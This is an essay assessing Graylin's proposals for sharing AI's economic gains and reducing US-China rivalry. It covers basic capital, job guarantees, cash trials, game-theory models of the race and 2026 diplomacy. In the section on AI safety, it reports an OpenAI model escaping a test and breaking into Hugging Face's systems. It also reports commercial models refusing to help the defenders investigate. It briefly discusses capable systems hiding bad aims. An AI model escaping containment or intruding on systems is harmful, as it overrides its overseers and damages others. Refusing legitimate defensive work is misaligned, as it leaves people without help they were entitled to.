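Berggruen and Gardels propose "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in AI companies or investment funds. They argue that American inequality grew because rich households own businesses while working-class households have little to invest. If AI moves income from wages to profits, owners gain automatically, whereas people on a basic income depend on legislators to raise it. Graylin partly agrees. In *Virtual Fireside* he calls for governments to "distribute capital, not just income", although the UBII he describes provides services and cash, not assets.

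The difficulty is the amount of capital needed. At a payout of 4% a year, an income of $10,000 requires $250,000 per person, or $85 trillion for the whole country, about half of all American household wealth in 2025. Unless AI makes assets far more valuable, a government would need decades to build such holdings, or would have to take them from their current owners.

A public wealth fund is a version of the same idea in which the state keeps the assets and pays a dividend. Sam Altman once championed UBI but now favors "collective ownership" of parts of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* cites Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund for over forty years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though more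 people worked part-time.

Alaska's oil dividend is an encouraging precedent on a small scale. It is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and the state already owned the oil. Politicians trying to balance the budget have often paid less than the traditional formula since 2016. Individual accounts would be harder for them to take money from, but people in trouble could sell their shares and end up with nothing.

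Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants to protect jobs instead. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects that UBI was a plan to cope with permanently higher joblessness, when the goal should be full employment. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, takes a similar view. She opposes both UBI and slowing AI down, and in 2026 she launched RAISE US with $500 million to help workers through the AI transition (Masters of Scale, *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*).

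The case for this approach is strong at present. The clearest damage so far is a shortage of first jobs, and helping firms train beginners addresses it much more directly than sending every adult a check. The training would also be useful even if AI progress stalled. But $500 million is only about $75 per unemployed American, so RAISE US can test programs and will need governments to expand them.

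A job guarantee would be much larger. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for federally guaranteed jobs at $25 an hour or more. A full-time job at that rate pays $52,000 a year. The $3 trillion that a $10,000 UBI would cost could pay the wages of about 58 million people, over a third of everyone now employed. Even including the cost of materials and managers, a guarantee would be cheaper than a UBI until displacement became enormous, and it would give each displaced worker far more. Its weakness is that the government would have to find tens of millions of useful jobs that AI can't do better, or the program would just be income support that people had to show up to receive.

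Since nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, a policy that adjusts to job losses seems wiser than a permanent one chosen now. Marinescu has proposed such a policy, which Greenwood summarizes. Displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and a top-up if their next job paid less. Everyone would get a "digital dividend" from taxes on the digital sector, and the dividend would rise with job losses.

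### What a cash trial can show

The best American evidence on a large monthly payment comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman helped fund. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the other group, and that the share in the labor market was 2 percentage points lower. Recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, a difference equal to roughly an eighth of the payments. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs or invest significantly more in education, although some younger recipients may have invested more in education.

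Sarah Miller and colleagues reported the health results in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). Stress and food insecurity fell at first, but the improvement faded after the first year. The researchers found no improvement in physical health.

These results make it unlikely that $1,000 a month would lead most people to quit their jobs. They give less support to the hope, which Graylin discussed with Culture and Code, that a basic income would release people's creativity. But the payments lasted only three years, and people who knew the money would stop had good reason to keep working.

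The trial also took place when jobs were plentiful, so it measured how much available work people give up, not how they live when they can't find work. The recipients were a tiny share of any city's tenants and workers, so the payments could not affect rents or wages, and nobody's taxes rose to fund them. A national UBI would affect rents and wages and raise taxes.

### Purpose without a job

Graylin accepts that a check would not replace everything people get from work. He uses the term "purpose engineering" for building new ways to find community, creativity and exploration, and for honoring service to others over wealth. He thinks immersive technology could help connect and retrain people, an idea that probably comes partly from his years at HTC.

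Research on unemployment shows why this is hard. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in clubs and politics. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a daily schedule, social contact, shared goals and status as well as pay. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money.

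A more recent experiment does separate them. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh simple paid work collecting data, and gave others cash without work. The work clearly improved people's mental well-being, while the cash alone had little effect. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. These results weaken the case for a policy of cash alone, but they support Graylin's position because even jobs invented by the researchers helped people. A refugee camp offers very little else to do, so the effect would probably be smaller somewhere like Ohio.

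Social expectations also affect how people feel about being out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, even though their daily lives barely changed. Nobody expected them to have a job any more. Part of the pain of unemployment is therefore shame, and people might feel much less of it in a society where few worked.

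People may need only a little work to get its benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in British survey data that up to eight hours of paid work a week was enough for the mental health gains of employment, with no clear benefit from more. If AI cuts the total amount of work, sharing the rest through a much shorter working week could preserve more well-being than keeping some people in full-time jobs and paying others to stay home. Graylin's pillars don't include a shorter working week.

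Honoring service over wealth seems possible, since soldiers, nurses and priests have often had more prestige than their pay would suggest. Status would still be scarce, because only a few people can be the most admired in a town, whatever the town admires. But competing for status through generosity does other people more good than competing for it through expensive possessions.

### Money and prices after abundance

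Graylin thinks money may even gain value for a time before systems based on time, service and social contribution replace it. He treats GDP-B as an early step, which is odd because GDP-B measures benefits in dollars.

Small systems of this kind already exist. In a time bank, an hour of gardening earns an hour of anyone else's help. This works among neighbors, but a surgeon who trained for fifteen years has little reason to offer surgery on the same terms as dog walking. If the system paid more for scarce skills, its credits would behave much like money. If it paid for "social contribution", someone would have to decide what counted, which is a great deal of power to give to an official or a model. The blog Continuations similarly criticizes AI abundance stories in general for leaving out questions of power.

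Graylin's idea of matching needs to capacity "without prices as the sole mediating mechanism" is fairly modest. Hospitals already take on new doctors through a matching algorithm, and kidney exchanges pair donors with patients without payment. Both work because each person needs one thing and the participants can rank their options. Planning a whole household's consumption is far more complicated. AI could learn people's preferences much better than any past planner, but people would still have a reason to exaggerate their needs if they could ask for more without giving anything up.

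Prices would be least useful for things with spare capacity, such as connectivity or AI tutoring. They would remain useful for land in a popular city and for the attention of a particular doctor or musician, because no one can make more of either. Graylin's economy could do without prices for much of what people need, but it would still have to ration a lot of what they want, and Continuations points out that wants may have no limit.

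Food banks are a useful test of prices because they give food away and don't seek profit. Until 2005, Feeding America, the largest American network, offered donated truckloads to local food banks in turn, without knowing what each already had. Then, as the economist Canice Prendergast describes, it gave them an artificial currency to bid with, with more going to those that served more poor people. Food banks bid heavily for cereal and pasta, while fresh produce, which many could get locally, went for very little. The prices showed needs the central office hadn't known about, and the poorer food banks did not lose out because they had more to spend. Graylin's aim of meeting everyone's needs may depend more on giving people similar budgets than on replacing prices.

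## Sharing the gains worldwide and the case against rivalry

An American income floor would not help a call-center worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI model, so Graylin's plan also needs an international part. In *Virtual Fireside*, he writes that the distribution question and the geopolitical question "are the same one". He connects them by arguing that the race with China takes money and attention away from the transition, that people who lose their jobs without support turn against the system, and that a country in turmoil is more likely to go to war.

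### From layoffs to unrest to war

The race diverts attention more clearly than it diverts public money. Companies pay for most of the $800 billion of American AI investment, so canceling a data center would not fund a retraining program. But fear of China is useful for arguing against regulating or taxing AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making this argument in newspaper ads and white papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used it in an essay against AI safety regulation.

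Graylin's discussion of unrest relies on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population. That is about 12 million people in the United States, and Graylin writes that roughly ten times as many workers are projected to have jobs exposed to AI.

These numbers measure different things. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. The 3.5% is the share of the population that took part in a campaign's largest single event, according to Commons Library. People in exposed jobs may still be employed and have no wish to protest. Even if every unemployed American marched on the same day, they would be only about 2% of the population.

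Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's 2011 to 2014 uprising failed even though more than 6% of the population joined at its peak. But most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so a smaller movement of displaced workers could still win. Chenoweth also warns that the rule may not apply to campaigns for reform, and workers who want income support are asking for a reform, which they can also vote for in a democracy.

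Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth provide better evidence for this step. They found that riots and demonstrations in Europe between 1919 and 2008 became more common when governments cut spending. This fits Graylin's claim that losing support is dangerous, but it does not identify a threshold.

The step from unrest to war is the weakest. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, and Japan invaded Manchuria during the Depression. But the United States responded to the Depression partly by passing laws to keep itself out of foreign wars. Taylor Fravel found that China offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and that its leaders were more willing to compromise when they faced threats at home. Unrest probably makes a government's foreign policy harder to predict, which is worrying between nuclear powers, but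 it doesn't reliably make governments aggressive.

### The proposals in "Beyond Rivalry"

"Beyond Rivalry" combines UBII and a GI Bill at home with five international projects. Graylin summarizes these projects in the "Windfall" essay without saying what they would cost or who would pay for them, so the third column below is inferred, mostly from how similar institutions raise money.

| Proposal | Purpose | Likely payers | Main beneficiaries |
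|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan for AI | Fund the transition in developing countries | Rich countries and perhaps China | Workers and governments in poorer countries |
| Global Data Pool | Train models on data from the whole world | Governments and the labs that use the data | People whose languages and cultures models now serve badly |
| CERN for AI | Do joint research on safety and innovation | Member states, according to income | Countries and firms without a leading lab |
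| IAEA for AI | Regulate advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites | Member states | Everyone, if inspection works |
| Guardian AI | Protect people from bad actors, other AI systems and their own mistakes | Probably the joint laboratory | Everyone, if the AI is trustworthy |

The Marshall Plan for AI would cost the most. The original plan cost the United States a little over 1% of its GDP a year for about four years, and 1% of US GDP today is roughly $310 billion. Graylin expects two to three billion people to come online or upgrade to devices that can run AI over the next decade, mostly in South Asia, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Divided among them, $310 billion a year would be between $100 and $155 each.

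There is a good moral case for paying. Models learned from the writing of people all over the world, but only a few countries can tax the companies that sell them. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centers and other outsourced office work, and the revenue from an American automation tax would not reach them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could shut billions of people out of its benefits.

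Graylin puts more weight on self-interest. He argues that the companies and governments that help these new users will gain customers, and that everyone will benefit from more stable states, less migration pressure and less extremism. The commercial gain looks too small to justify the plan. If 2.5 billion people each paid a dollar a month, sales would be $30 billion a year, a tenth of the plan's cost, and by Graylin's own argument about the AGI windfall, competition would remove most of the profit. Commercial self-interest justifies selling cheap models to poor countries, but justifying large transfers requires the moral argument or a strong belief in the benefits of stability.

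The original Marshall Plan is also an odd model for ending a rivalry, since Congress funded it largely out of fear of the Soviet Union. Rivalry may already be having a similar effect with AI, and poor countries could get cheap AI because the United States and China are competing for influence over them. Malaysia's national AI platform, for example, uses a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and American companies have good reason to make a better offer.

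Graylin thinks the joint laboratory would save money because about a hundred labs are now building nearly the same model. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he says existing data centers could train one very capable model, which companies could then adapt for medicine or business. Yet a new one-gigawatt data center site would cost $45 to $50 billion by Graylin's figures, about thirty times CERN's annual budget of roughly $1.5 billion. A single laboratory would also end the competition that pushes model prices down, unless it gave its model away. But giving a very powerful model to everyone would make the inspectors' work much harder.

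The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory led by the European Union and open to "like-minded" countries, with the benefits shared among participating governments and businesses. The laboratory would be easier to set up because its members already trust each other. For the same reason, it would probably leave out China and do little about the rivalry.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't count the copies of a model. Small models can also be dangerous. Graylin cites researchers who in 2022 reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery model and produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours on a desktop computer. Inspectors watching large data centers would have missed this work.

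Graylin's favorite precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He says it worked because scientists agreed on the threat, substitutes existed and governments could verify compliance. It also worked because rich countries paid poorer ones to comply and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Graylin leaves out these two reasons, but an AI treaty would probably need similar payments and trade restrictions.

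### Does AI get safer as it gets smarter?

Guardian AI is based on Graylin's prediction that risk rises while AI is immature, peaks at about today's level of AI, and then falls as systems learn to reason about consequences. He compares immature AI to a toddler holding a knife and mature AI to a surgeon holding one. He also argues that intelligence and compassion go together, citing a correlation between emotional intelligence and compassion in people.

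In his view, training AI for strict obedience produces "Slave AI", which can refuse a request but can't judge whether refusing is right. His example is from summer 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safety systems couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company's engineers used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

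The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Graylin replies that this is true of possible minds in general but not necessarily of the ones companies are building. The reply is fair, because language models learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it. But it gives no reason to expect the systems' values to be good. Greater ability makes a system with bad goals more dangerous, and an understanding of other minds can be used to deceive people as well as to help them.

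Graylin acknowledges that a more capable system might also hide bad aims better, so good behavior is weak evidence of good aims. He says he would change his mind if several research programs found that models sought power as they got smarter, but he would not count models that pursue a badly specified objective. Many researchers expect AI to go wrong in that way, so his test excludes much of the evidence that could count against him.

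### A dividend or a share

*The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* contains two other plans for sharing AI's gains across borders. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend in case AI breaks the link between work and income. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving development to companies but encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development, strengthen corporate governance and reduce the risk that a state seizes the companies.

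A dividend reaches everyone but needs an enormous amount of money. Giving every person in the world a dollar a day would cost $3 trillion a year, a tenth of what Graylin says the world pays white-collar workers. All the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would provide about $14 per person a year.

Open investment is much easier to start because stock markets already exist. It would also give Chinese investors a reason to want an American company to succeed. But people who live on three dollars a day can't buy shares, so they would benefit only if their governments bought some for them. The United States and China most need a stake in each other's companies, but according to Graylin, investment between them has almost stopped.

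Both plans work best if AI companies become extremely profitable, which Graylin doubts will happen. If he is right, poor countries will gain more from cheap models than from dividends or shares, but otherwise they will need a claim on the profits. Governments could prepare for either outcome. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level. The companies would owe nothing if their profits never reached that level.

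### The stag hunt

Graylin's argument for cooperation uses a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this illustrative table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one:

| | China hunts the stag | China hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **US hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US hunts hares** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

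Hunting hares always yields 3. If *p* is the chance that the other side joins the stag hunt, hunting the stag yields 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. Both countries could therefore want the stag and still sensibly hunt hares, because neither is sure enough that the other will join the stag hunt.

For Graylin, the stag is safe AGI and the hares are good-enough models spread through the economy. He places the United States in the top right corner of the table, hunting the stag alone while China collects hares. In the *Misdiagnosing* essay, he recommends that both countries concentrate on hares first and hunt the stag together later, once they better understand how to manage its risks. The first step requires no trust, because if the table is right, the United States would raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by changing its own policy, whatever China did.

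Boris Babic and Brian Wong support part of this view in Fortune (2026). They point out that one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so OpenAI did not have to exclude Chinese users. That is a good reason to think both countries can gain from commercial AI. But the 0 in the table depends on the claim that neither country could build AGI alone, and their argument doesn't show that.

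### The case for racing

Someone who expects the first country with AGI to gain a lasting lead will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a different game.

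In their model, two countries each choose a careful or a fast pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than half. If either goes fast, both lose *c* through accidents, misuse or conflict. Going fast raises a country's expected prize by *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, both countries can settle on the careful pace, but they can also get stuck at the fast one.

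Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so that *g* is 24. If the cost *c* is 10, each country races and ends up with 50, although both would get 60 by being careful. If *c* is 40, being careful is better when the probability that the other side is also careful is above *g*/*c*, here 24/40, or 60%. In the prisoner's dilemma this threshold is over 100%, so no amount of trust makes being careful the better choice.

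The best argument for a large *g* is that AI may soon do most AI research. If that made research ten times faster, a lab that reached this speed three months before its rival would gain thirty months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival sped up. A country that far ahead could also slow down for safety without falling behind, whereas a country level with its rival could not.

Differences in values can raise the stakes further. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks Washington is right to worry about military and economic advantage, and adds that the rivalry will also shape AI's ethical character, including how it affects privacy and the individual's relationship with the state. Anyone who expects China to use AGI to spread authoritarian rule will set *B* very low.

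Graylin gives several reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be permanent. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, software leaks easily, and the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from over a year to two or three months by May 2026. He also argues that even a highly intelligent machine needs time to run physical experiments. These are good reasons, but the evidence on catching up comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

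He also says the countries are in a repeated game, so each can copy the other's last move and reward cooperation. Abraham and colleagues allow for repeated play, but in their version AGI can arrive in any round and ends the game. Threats of later punishment work well only if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This problem would disappear if, as Graylin believes, there is no finish line, but his short timetable for AI's effects makes it worse for anyone who expects one.

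Graylin's optimism about safety also weakens his case against rivalry. If AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable, *c* is small and racing looks more attractive. He accepts that the military race is a prisoner's dilemma but treats the commercial one as a stag hunt. Governments can't easily separate the two, because a model that finds bugs for a bank can also find them in a power grid.

In a policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The disagreement is mainly about how large *g* and *c* are.

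### What China is racing for

Graylin's case is stronger if China is focused on putting AI to use rather than on reaching AGI first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in six sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government requires safety and content checks before models go public, and a Chinese court ruled that employers must try retraining or reassigning a worker before dismissing them merely because AI can do the job. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed the sales. Graylin argues that a country desperate to reach AGI first would have taken them.

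The chip decision shows that China values independence, but a country preparing for a long race might make the same choice. Graylin goes too far when he says that China has no race narrative. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes China's AI Plus plan as calling AI "a new focus of international competition".

Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that perhaps one or two Chinese labs are pursuing AGI. Grace Shao disagrees in *Virtual Fireside*, saying that the founders of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all very serious about it and that Alibaba talks publicly about superintelligence. She sees a difference of emphasis, since Chinese founders have less money and fewer chips and so think harder about whether they can afford to run what they build.

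Shao's account makes it riskier for the United States to slow down alone. But it also removes an obstacle to Graylin's long-term plan, which, like a stag hunt in game theory, needs a partner who wants the shared reward.

### US-China talks up to December 2026

The United States and China published national AI plans in July 2025, and neither mentioned the other country. Before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published a collection in which Xiao called AI safety one of the few areas left for meaningful cooperation. At the summit, Trump said the governments were considering "some kind of mechanism on guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a safety protocol. Graylin called this the closest the world had come to a Montreal Protocol for AI.

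Relations were less friendly in the following months. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as a standard technique, according to the Reuters article "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026). On September 8, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Xi Jinping was due in the United States on September 24, and Graylin had hoped the visit would start work on shared safety tests.

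The US government kept tightening its controls after the visit. Since November 19, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...". In early December, Congress was considering even stricter limits.

Graylin argues that such controls mostly push China to make its own chips, but they may work better than he allows. The Business Times reported in November 2026 ("US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development") that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centers.

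Graylin used to expect trade to keep relations between the two countries stable, but he now says its effect has been much weaker than he assumed, because "nationalism keeps outbidding economic self-interest". This weakens his argument that sharing AI serves a country's own interests. If the profits from existing trade could not hold the two countries together, the prospect of future customers in Africa and Asia probably won't either.

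He now puts more hope in measures against shared risks: a hotline for AI incidents, warnings about vulnerabilities in each other's banks and power grids, and checks on companies that make DNA to order. These look much more achievable than a joint laboratory. A country that answers a hotline gives up almost none of its lead, so *g* is close to zero, and even two governments that expect the worst of each other could agree to set one up.
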